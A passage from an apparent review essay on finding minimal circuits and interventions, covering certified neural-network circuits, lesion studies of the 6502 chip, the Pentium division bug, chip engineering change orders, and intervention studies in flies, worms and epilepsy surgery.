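Hadad and colleagues want a circuit to match the whole network on all of the infinitely many images in a small region around each given image. They combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. Then they use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. They compare these certified circuits with circuits found by testing a sample of images.

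| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time for a sampled circuit | Average time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

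All the certified circuits held throughout the region, and on average they were only about one to three components larger. So sampling gave a misleading result more often than not, and certification took thousands of times longer. The networks were also small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a different guarantee, about how the circuit depends on the examples used to find it. This dependence is often a problem: changing a few photographs of crocodiles can change the "crocodile circuit" that a search finds. They therefore repeat the search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. They accept or reject a component only if the searches agree about it often enough, and leave undecided components out of the circuit.

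They can then prove, with high statistical confidence, that these decisions would stay the same if a certain number of examples were added, deleted or replaced. For instance, if each search drops each example with 90% probability and the method requires more than 90% agreement, any four such edits would leave the decisions unchanged.

This works with any search method, and Anani and colleagues applied it to larger models than Hadad and colleagues could handle, including the language model GPT-2 Small. Their circuits had up to 80% fewer components than the ordinary ones. But the guarantee covers stability, not minimality, so a search that included the same superfluous component every time would pass.

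### Worst cases and typical cases

Hardness results such as those of Adolfi and colleagues concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem must fail on some networks, but these may be networks that nobody would build or train. The party network, for example, was constructed only for the proof. The results also depend on conjectures, and a proof that P = NP would undo most of them. It wouldn't affect the undecidability theorem, because Rice's theorem doesn't assume P ≠ NP.

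Adolfi and colleagues defend the focus on worst cases by arguing that researchers know too little about real networks to assume anything more favourable. They also argue that the theory fits the mixed results of existing methods. One popular method removes components one at a time, as long as each removal hardly changes the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain why its circuits often look convincing but still contain unnecessary parts.

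This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that trained networks are among the hard cases, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks might have a structure that makes them easier to analyse, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. If such a structure exists, they want researchers to describe it and build it into algorithms with guarantees. Simas did this with the decision tree, and Gurushankar and Grover did it with the FFT. In both cases the structure was already known, whereas researchers would first have to discover it in a brain or a trained network.

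## What do computer chips show?

Engineers designed computer chips and know their structure, so researchers can check any claim about how a chip works. This makes chips useful for testing methods meant for brains. Researchers can also use chips to see what people who understand a system can change in it, and how few edits they need.

### Three games on one processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 processor the way neuroscientists study a brain. The chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 group had already photographed its silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, connect. With this wiring diagram, a computer can simulate the voltage on every wire.

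Jonas and Kording used three games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers ran ten seconds of each game as it started up. They had data that neuroscientists lack, including the complete wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, and they could change anything in the simulation.

### Disabling every transistor in turn

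Neuroscientists use lesions to find out which behaviours depend on a given part of the brain. Jonas and Kording did the same with each transistor. They forced its input high, which left the transistor permanently on, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Exactly two | 200 |
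| Exactly one | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the third row do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, that have nothing to do with any particular game. The games differ in their instructions, which the processor reads from memory. A "Donkey Kong transistor" is therefore just one that Donkey Kong needs before its first frame and the other two games don't. Someone who found this pattern in a brain might conclude that the transistors specialise in particular games, a reading Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Testing a fourth game would probably change the list. The 1,565 transistors in the last row are not superfluous either, since a game can draw its first frame and still go wrong later.

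Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same problem, because behaviours that require only one aspect of the brain are extremely difficult to find.

### The other methods

They also tried six other kinds of analysis.

| Method | Result | Why it helped little |
|---|---|---|
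| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating how often a transistor switches on to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences in a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seem almost independent, but the group as a whole is not | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
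| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | In Pitfall, it missed the influence of one register, the accumulator, on the others |
| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | This reveals little about how the processor handles information |

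Many of these results looked surprisingly like results from real brains, yet the methods did not reveal how the chip works. That should worry neuroscientists, because they use the same methods to study brains.

### What would have counted as understanding

Jonas and Kording compared their results with what computer science students learn about processors. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, carries it out, and then fetches the next. For example, an instruction may add the contents of two registers, small stores that each hold one byte. The unit that does the addition contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of adders for single bits. These are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors. An engineer knows which area of the chip contains each module and how the module's outputs depend on its inputs.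 Jonas and Kording consider knowing where a function is located only a first step.

This is a good description of what an expert knows, but it doesn't provide a test that works for other systems. We can check an account of the 6502 against a textbook, but nobody has a correct account of a brain to check against. Gurushankar and Grover cite the study as one of the two works that led them to look for a formal definition.

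The scientists could judge the methods because they already knew how the chip works, although *Science News*, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, calls the experiments "rigged" for that reason. A more serious objection is that brains differ from processors. Jonas and Kording accept that neurons are noisy and typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and that healthy parts of a brain can take over from damaged ones. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip *easier* to analyse, since it is small, is deterministic and has only one kind of part.

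This reply works for size and noise but less well for organisation. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy can summarise the brain as it can a microprocessor. If it can't, a method that fails to recover a chip's hierarchy might still reveal something useful about a brain.

Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, argue that researchers lacked a hypothesis, not data. Researchers who suspected that the processor does arithmetic could have looked for one-bit adders, as Jonas and Kording also suggest. Searching for specific components like this helps most when researchers already have some idea of how such systems work, which engineers have for chips and neuroscientists often lack for brains.

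### What a list of lesions can predict

Jonas and Kording's list of lesions is enough to pass the minimal-intervention test for some targets. Suppose the only targets are to stop one game from starting and let the other two start. If we count a permanent change as one intervention, any suitable transistor from the list of 186 is a minimum intervention set, because zero interventions would leave all three games running. Identifying one transistor out of 3,510 takes only 12 bits, so a tiny program could give the right answer without any information about what the transistor does.

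It is often easy to find out how to break something by trying, and the list records such trials. It doesn't help someone who wants to change what the processor does, for example by altering one kind of arithmetic and leaving everything else the same. The list records only whether three games start after a change to a single transistor. Changing several transistors together can have an effect that changing any one of them alone does not, and there are about 6.2 million pairs of transistors and 4.4 quadrillion sets of five.

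### Five missing transistors

The designers of the Ricoh 2A03, the chip in the Nintendo Entertainment System, made a change of this kind. The 2A03 contains a 6502 processor without a working decimal mode. In decimal mode, the 6502 treats a byte as two decimal digits, so 24 + 56 gives 80. Without it, the same bytes give 7A, because 4 + 6 makes ten, which is written as the single digit A in base 16. Decimal mode corrects the A to 0 and carries the 1.

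A patent seems to have prompted the change. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6502DecimalMode* quotes a history of the computer company Commodore, in which the programmer Robert Russell recalls inspecting the Nintendo chip with one of the original 6502 engineers. Russell says the designers "had gone in and deleted the circuitry where our patents were".

Photographs of the chip show that its designers altered just five transistors. Two of these normally help to correct the result of a subtraction, and three the result of an addition. The designers deleted the part of each transistor that controls the current, so the transistor is permanently on and current can always pass. Jonas and Kording made the same kind of change in their lesions. Programs can still turn decimal mode on and off, and the processor keeps track of the setting, but the setting no longer affects the arithmetic.

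All five transistors would probably have been among the 1,565 that had no effect in Jonas and Kording's test, since an error in decimal arithmetic doesn't necessarily stop a game from drawing its first frame. The designers could find them because they knew, or had worked out, what each one was for.

Five interventions may not be the minimum. One control signal operates the two transistors for subtraction and another operates the three for addition, so holding both signals at the value for "no correction" should have the same effect. If the nodes are signals instead of transistors, two interventions might be enough. The designers had no reason to care about this count, since deleting a few shapes from one layer of the chip's design was an easy way to get what they wanted.

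### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor gave a slightly wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

The Pentium divides numbers using a form of long division in base 4. At each step, it uses the first few bits of the divisor and remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the processor correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high. In base 10, for instance, it could write 29 as three tens minus one. But later digits can't make up for a 0 where the digit should have been 2.

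In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) reconstructed the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. Sixteen entries that should have been 2 were 0. By luck, the processor never reaches 11 of them, and it reaches the other five in only about one of every nine billion random divisions. Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out some entries. Shirriff thinks someone made a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end, because this would explain all 16.

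The engineer Tim Coe had already worked out much of this without opening a chip. Someone else had collected 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong. Coe inferred from the pattern in these numbers that the processor was dividing in base 4, and from the rarity of the errors that it used a particular type of adder. Coe then built a simulation that reproduced the errors and identified the faulty entries. This success supports Krauss and Schilling's point about hypotheses, because Coe had far less data than Jonas and Kording but had designed circuits of this kind.

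Changing five entries is enough to correct every division. Each of the five can cause an error, so a repair to the table has to change all five. Newspapers reported at the time that Intel had added circuitry to the chip. Shirriff examined a corrected chip and found that Intel had instead put a 2 in *every* unused entry and removed about a third of the rows that store the table.

The table got smaller because of the way the chip stores it. Each row of transistors represents a pattern of input bits and covers all the entries that match it. The first row, for example, has nine transistors, which specify nine of the 11 input bits. The other two bits can be anything, so the row covers four entries. The original table had a jagged edge between the 2s and the unused entries, which took many rows to represent. Without this edge, Intel needed 74 rows instead of 112. The new patterns are completely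 different from the old ones, so nobody can point to the transistors that fixed the bug.

Intel's repair was therefore not the smallest, whether one counts changed entries or changed transistors. In a thread posted as kenshirriff, Shirriff estimates that removing about six transistors from a finished chip would be enough, though this doesn't prove that six is the minimum. A row that loses a transistor ignores one more bit and so covers twice as many entries. Removing the right transistors would make existing rows cover the five faulty entries, along with some unused entries, which does no harm. Shirriff notes that the method would fail if only the faulty entries were allowed to change. So a repair that changes the fewest entries can require more transistor changes than one that changes additional entries.

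Intel's repair was better by other measures. It is easy to describe and results in a smaller circuit. Intel was going to make new chips anyway, so it had little reason to minimise the number of transistors it changed. This doesn't count against Intel's engineers under the 2021 definition, which requires that someone be able to find a minimum set, not that they use it.

### Engineering change orders

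Chip companies often want the smallest change. If they discover a bug late or revise the specification, they want to avoid repeating the months of work spent optimising the chip's layout. They therefore use an engineering change order, a modification that preserves as much of the existing design as possible. If the company has already made the masks, the expensive templates for manufacturing the chip, engineers can sometimes use spare components that they placed across the chip for this purpose, so that only the wiring needs new masks.

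*Engineering Change Order for Combinational and Sequential Design Rectification* (Jiang, Kravets and Lee, 2020) states the problem in a form close to the 2021 definition. The task is to modify a finished circuit "with minimum changes" so that it behaves identically to a second circuit, which has the desired behaviour. The modification is called a patch. Unlike an intervention in the 2021 sense, a patch can also read signals from elsewhere in the circuit.

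Software that does this has to find the places to change and then work out what to put there. The rules of the 2017 ICCAD Contest, a competition for chip-design software, include a small example in which the place is given. The circuit's inputs are *a*, *b* and *c*. Its second output is 1 if a signal *t* is 1 or if *b* and *c* are both 0. Contestants must supply a rule for *t* that gives this output the desired values.

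| *a*, *b*, *c* | Desired output | Output if *t* is 0 | Value *t* must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A patch exists because every row has at least one value of *t* that works. If the desired output for 0, 0, 0 were 0, no rule for *t* would work, because the output there is 1 whatever *t* is.

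Real circuits have far too many inputs for such a table, so the software translates both circuits into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver. The formula is true for any input where the first circuit gives the wrong output whether *t* is 0 or 1. If the solver finds such an input, no patch at *t* will work. If it proves that there is none, a patch exists.

The software can then search for the patch by trial and correction. It generates a rule that works for a sample of inputs, then uses the solver to search for an input on which the patched circuit and the desired one still differ. If the solver finds one, the software adds it to the sample and generates a new rule. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the patch is correct for all inputs, even though the sample may contain only a small fraction of them.

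### Scoring a patch

Programs in the 2017 contest had 30 minutes for each problem. The organisers gave each signal a weight to represent the physical cost of using it, and a patch cost the total weight of the signals it read. If two patches cost the same, the one with fewer logic gates ranked higher. In the example, each input has a weight of 5. The circuit already computes *g₁* = *a* AND *b* and *g₂* = *a* XOR *c* for its other output, and these have a weight of 2 each. The rules compare four possible patches:

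| Rule for *t* | Cost | Gates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g₁* OR *g₂* | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* XOR *c*) | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND NOT *a*) | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| *g₁* AND *g₂* | 4 | 1 | 0 (wrong output) |

The first two rules compute the same function of *a*, *b* and *c*. The first needs less added logic because it reuses signals that the circuit already computes, and a program given only the circuit's input-output behaviour could not have found it.

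An earlier contest left more of the search to the contestants. In *ICCAD-2012 CAD contest in finding the minimal logic difference for functional ECO*, Jong, Wang and colleagues (2012) gave them an old circuit and a new one, and asked for programs that identify how they differ. The program that found the minimal patch would win.

### Finding where to change a circuit

A theorem that Jiang and colleagues derive from earlier work applies more directly to rewriting nodes than the hardness results for ablation and clamping do. Suppose someone has already chosen the places to change and the signals that each new rule may read. Deciding whether *any* rules would then give the right outputs for all inputs is NEXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, whether or not P = NP. The problem is hard because the rules see different signals but must still work together. It becomes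 more manageable if all the rules can read the same signals, or if each reads only a few.

In practice, programs also use similarities between the two circuits. One such program, DeltaSyn, works forwards from the inputs, looking for signals that are equivalent in both circuits, and backwards from the outputs, looking for parts with the same structure. The patch then only needs to replace the logic between them.

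*Learning to Automate the Design Updates From Observed Engineering Changes* (Kravets, Jiang and Riener, 2020) describes a real change order in which the designers only wanted to add a condition to one line of the chip's source code, changing "*a* and not *b*" to "*a* and not *b* and *d*". But the chip contained 48 copies of the module with this line, and each copy influenced 40 outputs. Optimisation software had also rearranged the circuit heavily. Kravets and colleagues use this case to show that a simple change may require a patch with over a hundred inputs and outputs.

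In another case, the patch was a single gate with four inputs, and the hard part was finding where to connect it. The signal that had to change ran along two wires to several places in the circuit, and only some of those places needed the new value. Three connections were enough to correct 128 outputs.

A designer can know exactly what a line of source code does and still need software to find a small patch for the finished chip. The software doesn't always find the smallest one. Kravets and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a way to choose a patch's inputs optimally for the change orders that occur in practice.

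Researchers are still working on both finding the signals to correct and generating the patch. Tung, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Rectification Signal Validation for Optimal Functional ECO Patch Generation*, describe the same two steps and aim for optimal patches. *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis* (2026) reviews several recent methods, including one that searches for minimal sets of signals for a patch to read. According to the same paper, another method would take significant engineering effort to reproduce because its developers have not released their scripts.

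These programs work from the full circuit description, so they don't have to meet the 2021 definition's limit on summary length. Whether finding a patch by search counts as understanding is a separate question. The designers of the 2A03 could have stated their solution in one sentence: permanently switch on the five transistors that correct decimal digits.

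## What do brain circuits show?

Researchers can test an account of a brain circuit by predicting the effect of an intervention on the circuit and then carrying it out. They have done this in flies and worms and, to a lesser extent, in people with epilepsy. Gurushankar and Grover use the brain's reward network to show how much neuroscientists would still have to learn to meet the 2021 definition.

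### The reward network

The reward network is a group of brain regions that produce the desire for a reward and reinforce behaviour that leads to one. It includes the ventral tegmental area, the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala, the hippocampus and parts of the frontal cortex.

Some of the earliest evidence came from lesions. In 1939 Klüver and Bucy reported that monkeys with damage to the temporal lobe and amygdala lost their fear, failed to learn from unpleasant experiences and became more sexually active. Later researchers recorded from neurons in animals. In all the regions listed above, and in several others, they found neurons that respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant stimuli.

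Researchers can now also distinguish groups of neurons within a region, partly thanks to optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The chemical messenger dopamine appears to reinforce rewarding behaviour in the core of the nucleus accumbens, but its effects in the surrounding shell can be rewarding or aversive. One part of the shell contains a "hotspot" for addiction, while a "coldspot" elsewhere reduces the response to addictive stimuli.

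Clinicians already use this knowledge to treat depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other disorders of this network with deep brain stimulation. The long-term implants mentioned in the first section deliver electrical pulses to a chosen region through electrodes. Bewernick and colleagues, whom Gurushankar and Grover cite, reported in 2010 that stimulating the nucleus accumbens lowered ratings of depression and anxiety in patients with treatment-resistant depression.

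A brain implant can help a patient even if nobody could have predicted its effect from an account of the circuit. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues write in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) that even a weak understanding of the reward circuit is motivating operations to place such implants. They wanted to study how to correct the circuit with minimal interventions, but simultaneous recordings from its regions were still rare, so they experimented on artificial neural networks.

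Gurushankar and Grover think the most important gap is that nobody knows what functions the nodes of the reward network compute. Neuroscientists often know that one group of neurons strengthens a response and another weakens it, but they don't know the rule that combines the two signals.

### A difference or a ratio

Gurushankar and Grover use a hypothetical example to show why the rule matters. The nucleus accumbens sends signals to two parts of the frontal cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. In the example, the prefrontal cortex receives *H* − *C*, where *H* is the hotspot's signal and *C* is the coldspot's. The orbitofrontal cortex may receive either *H* − *C* or the ratio *H*/*C*. In both cases, a stronger hotspot signal raises both outputs and a stronger coldspot signal lowers them. An experiment that records only the direction of each effect can't distinguish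 the two possibilities.

Suppose a clinician wants both outputs to equal half of *H*. The coldspot has a separate node for each output, and both nodes get *C* from a common source.

| *C* | Output to prefrontal cortex | Output to orbitofrontal cortex, if a difference | Output to orbitofrontal cortex, if a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If both outputs are differences, one intervention that makes the common source send half of *H* is enough. If one output is a ratio, *C* must be 4 for the prefrontal cortex and 2 for the orbitofrontal cortex. The source can't send both values, so the clinician has to intervene at both coldspot nodes. More generally, for both outputs to equal (1 − γ)*H*, where γ is between 0 and 1, *C* must be γ*H* for the difference and 1/(1 − γ) for the ratio.

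The two requirements happen to agree when *H* is 4 and the target is half of *H*, because *C* = 2 then gives an output of 2 in both cases. Someone who tested only that value would wrongly conclude that one intervention is always enough. The example assumes the common source already receives the hotspot's signal, because otherwise no new rule would let it track *H*.

A more quantitative experiment would reveal the rule. If *H* is 8 and *C* is 2, doubling both signals raises their difference from 6 to 12 but leaves their ratio at 4. Doing this in a brain would be harder than on paper, because it would require setting two signals precisely and measuring the result. Gurushankar and Grover hope that computer science and information theory can help neuroscientists design experiments that identify the functions of nodes as well as their influence.

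### Starting and stopping a fly's meal

Researchers can sometimes predict which neurons will start or stop a simple behaviour even if they don't know each neuron's exact rule. When a hungry fruit fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so researchers can judge whether MN9 is active by watching the fly.

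*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of 127,400 neurons built from the fly's wiring diagram. All the neurons follow the same rule. Each has a voltage that drifts back to −52 millivolts when the neuron receives no signals. When another neuron fires, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. Whether it rises or falls depends on which chemical messenger the firing neuron probably releases. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52. The model's only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse.

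The model's response depended heavily on its wiring. When Shiu and colleagues made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only one simulation out of 100.

They then switched on each of the 200 neurons that responded most strongly to sugar, one at a time, to see whether MN9 would fire. They also silenced each one while the sugar-sensing neurons were active, to see whether MN9 would fire at least 20% less. In the model, 47 of the neurons could activate MN9 alone, and silencing any one of 14 of those 47 weakened MN9's response to sugar.

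Shiu and colleagues tested such predictions in living flies, using light to switch chosen types of neurons on or off. One experiment covered 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region, with ten flies for each type. Another tested which cells a fly needs in order to extend its proboscis to water.

| Intervention | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on one cell type | 11 types lift the rostrum | 10 of the 11 did |
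| Switch on one cell type | 95 types don't | 4 of the 95 did |
| Silence one cell type while the fly tastes water | 6 types weaken the response | 5 of the 6 did |
| Silence one cell type while the fly tastes water | 5 types don't | 1 of the 5 did |

In the first experiment, 101 of the 106 predictions were right, but only 14 of the cell types lift the rostrum, so predicting "no effect" every time would have gotten 92 right. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they could test agreed with the experiments, or 84% without the 106 cell types.

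Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead inhibit MN9, though not strongly enough to prevent the response to very sweet food. It also predicted that neurons that detect bitter tastes would prevent even that response. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Activating either group reduced the response to a weak sugar solution, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from responding to a solution 20 times stronger.

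### Why some fly predictions failed

Shiu and colleagues traced some of the model's errors to its assumptions. In living flies, switching on a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it doesn't. Phantom inhibits a second cell type, Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, a third type that helps activate MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by releasing Roundup from inhibition. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons never fire without input, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing.

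Switching on or silencing another cell type, Usnea, affects feeding, but the model predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out. They reduced, in Usnea cells only, the activity of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, and this had the same effect as silencing the cells.

The effect of an intervention also depended on the input. Silencing a single neuron in the model usually had the largest effect when the sugar taste was weak. With a stronger taste, other routes to MN9 could make up for the loss. A target such as "never extend the proboscis to sugar" may therefore require more interventions than "ignore weak sugar".

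If a cell type counts as a single node, each of the 10 correct predictions of rostrum lifting identifies a minimum intervention set, because the target is for MN9 to fire without any taste and it would stay silent with no intervention. But Shiu and colleagues found these cells by trying them one at a time in a simulation of the whole brain, so the model isn't a short summary. A stored list of the results would be short, but like the list of chip lesions in the previous section, it would reveal little about how the circuit works. The model is more useful than the list because it can predict effects that nobody has observed yet.

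The model also suggested an intervention on several neurons at once. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to aBN1, a neuron that helps start grooming. JO-CE connects through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78, but the model predicted that only JO-CE would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction. In the model, JO-F also connects to three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, and silencing all three lets JO-F activate it. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this in flies. To meet the 2021 definition, they would also have to show that silencing only one or two of the three isn't enough.

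### Which neurons does a worm need?

In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) made predictions about the roundworm without simulating its neurons. They needed to know only which cells connect to each other, not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit.

They used network control theory, the study of whether outside signals can bring a network into any desired state. The nodes that receive these signals are the driver nodes introduced in an earlier section. Suppose node 1 sends the same signal to nodes 2 and 3. A driver at node 1 can influence all three, but nodes 2 and 3 always rise and fall together, so it can't set them to independent values. Adding a second driver at node 2 or 3 makes this possible.

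To count the drivers that a larger network needs, we choose as many links as possible, with no two starting at the same node and no two ending at the same node. Each node that no chosen link leads to needs its own signal. In the example, both links start at node 1, so we can choose only one. No chosen link leads to node 1 or to the node at the end of the other link, so the network needs two drivers.

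In the worm, a gentle touch activates a few known sensory neurons, whose signals pass through a network of 279 neurons to 95 muscles. Yan and colleagues asked how many of these muscles could move independently, and whether removing a neuron would reduce that number. If five neurons supply seven muscles with independent signals, at most five of the muscles can move independently. If one of the neurons is removed, signals may still reach all seven muscles, but at most four can move independently.

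In the intact worm, 89 muscles were independently controllable. Yan and colleagues then removed each of 103 classes of neurons from the network, and most removals made no difference. They identified nine classes that matter for controlling the muscles and three more that matter for controlling the motor neurons. Earlier research had linked 11 of these 12 classes to movement. The exception was PDB, a single neuron that is one of the five in the example above.

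The analysis also predicted that, among six similar neurons, removing DD04, DD05 or DD06 would reduce control of the muscles, but removing DD01, DD02 or DD03 would not. Yan and colleagues tested several of these predictions by destroying single neurons with a laser, filming the worms, and comparing them with worms that had gone through a mock procedure.

| Neuron destroyed | Should it matter? | Worms without it | Comparison worms | Result |
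|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 | 35 | Fewer deep turns towards the belly side |
| DD02 | No | 52 | 58 | No significant change |
| DD03 | No | 21 | 23 | No significant change |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 | 23 | Less tail movement |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 | 58 | Less tail movement |

The effects were fairly subtle. Normal worms make most of their deepest turns towards the belly side. The share was 81.9% in the comparison worms but only 63.8% in worms without PDB. All five results agreed with the predictions, although 21 worms may be too few to rule out a small effect of DD03. The experiments did not settle the predictions about DD01 and DD06.

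The researchers' measure of movement could also hide effects. They described each worm's posture as a combination of four basic shapes, which account for 95% of the variation in body shape. In the same team's follow-up, *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (2018), Towlson, Vértes and colleagues acknowledge that this is a coarse measure of 95 muscles. Even mutant worms with severe defects in signalling between neurons usually overlap with normal worms on this measure.

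### Does the count depend on what the nodes do?

A common objection to this method is that the number of drivers depends on how each node behaves by itself as well as on the wiring. In the earlier example, let nodes 2 and 3 start at 0, and let each keep a fraction of its old value at every tick and add the signal from node 1. If both keep half, they always have the same value. If node 2 keeps nothing and node 3 keeps half, one driver can set them to any pair of values with two signals, although the wiring is the same. For example, if node 1 sends 8 and then 1, node 2 ends at 1 and node 3 ends at 5 (half of 8, plus 1).

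Some critics claim that a single signal can control any network in which every node influences itself. Towlson and colleagues reply that this result assumes the signal goes directly to every node, whereas a touch activates only a few sensory neurons. They also report a proof that the predictions for the worm still hold if neurons have one kind of self-influence and muscles another. In 2018 they had not yet explored the most realistic case, in which every cell behaves differently.

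Their reply addresses the claim about a single signal but not the three-node example, where the signal goes only to node 1 and the result still depends on how nodes 2 and 3 behave. So the wiring alone doesn't guarantee that the predictions are correct, and the experiments are better evidence for them. Towlson and colleagues say much the same about their simplifying assumptions.

The results also depend on which links are included. The original analysis included gap junctions, electrical connections that can carry current either way, and treated each as a pair of one-way links. Towlson and colleagues later suspected that this overestimated how well the worm can control its muscles. When they left gap junctions out, they still identified all the original neurons, and they added three neuron classes for muscle control that other research has linked to movement. The original analysis had missed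 one of these, RID, altogether.

Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, extended the method to neurons that seem unimportant when removed individually. They predicted that removing any of 58 pairs or 46 triplets would reduce control of the muscles. These are a small fraction of the 38,781 pairs and about 3.6 million triplets that 279 neurons form. If neither neuron of a pair matters alone, the pair is an inclusion-minimal set for impairing movement. It isn't a minimum set if any impairment counts, because removing PDB alone impairs movement.

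The control analysis predicts less than the 2021 definition requires. It predicts that a worm will lose some control over its muscles, but not how the worm will move afterwards or which change would produce a desired movement. But it explains the loss by the fact that four neurons can't send five independent signals, which a person can follow without running a simulation. In this respect it is closer than the fly model to the kind of understanding Gao and Ganguli wanted, although the fly model predicts more.

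### Planning epilepsy surgery

Surgeons treat some cases of drug-resistant epilepsy by removing the tissue where seizures begin. If they remove too little, the seizures may continue, but removing healthy tissue can cause other harm, so their aim is close to finding a minimum intervention set. Gurushankar and Grover cite *Virtual resection predicts surgical outcome for drug-resistant epilepsy*, by Kini and colleagues (2019), as work that seeks "a similar minimalism" by cutting links in epileptic networks. In a virtual resection, researchers remove part of a patient's brain network in a model and calculate how this changes the rest.

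*Individualized epidemic spreading models predict epilepsy surgery outcomes* models a seizure as an epidemic that spreads between brain regions along the patient's own connections. The researchers fitted the model to recorded seizures in 15 patients. They then used it to search for the best resection for each of 34 patients, without knowing what the surgeons had removed or whether the operation had worked.

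These model-based resections were smaller for patients who became seizure-free than for those who didn't. The researchers suggest that the two groups may differ in how their brain networks are organised, or in their test results before surgery. If the finding holds up, the size of the best resection in a model could help doctors judge a patient's chances. But the finding doesn't prove that the small resections would have worked, because the surgeons followed their own plans.

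The best-known model of this kind is the Virtual Epileptic Patient. According to the review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, its developers use brain scans to divide a patient's brain into regions and estimate the connections between them. They model each region with equations that allow it to switch between normal activity and a seizure. The software then fits these equations to seizures recorded with electrodes inside the patient's brain to estimate how readily each region starts a seizure.

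The developers first compared the model's results with doctors' past decisions in 53 patients. About 60% of the regions it identified were in the zone that doctors had identified as the source of the seizures. Of these patients, 25 had undergone surgery. Surgeons had left about 3% of the regions identified by the model in patients who became seizure-free, and about 41% in the others. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* explains that the regions left in this second group may well have still been able to cause seizures.

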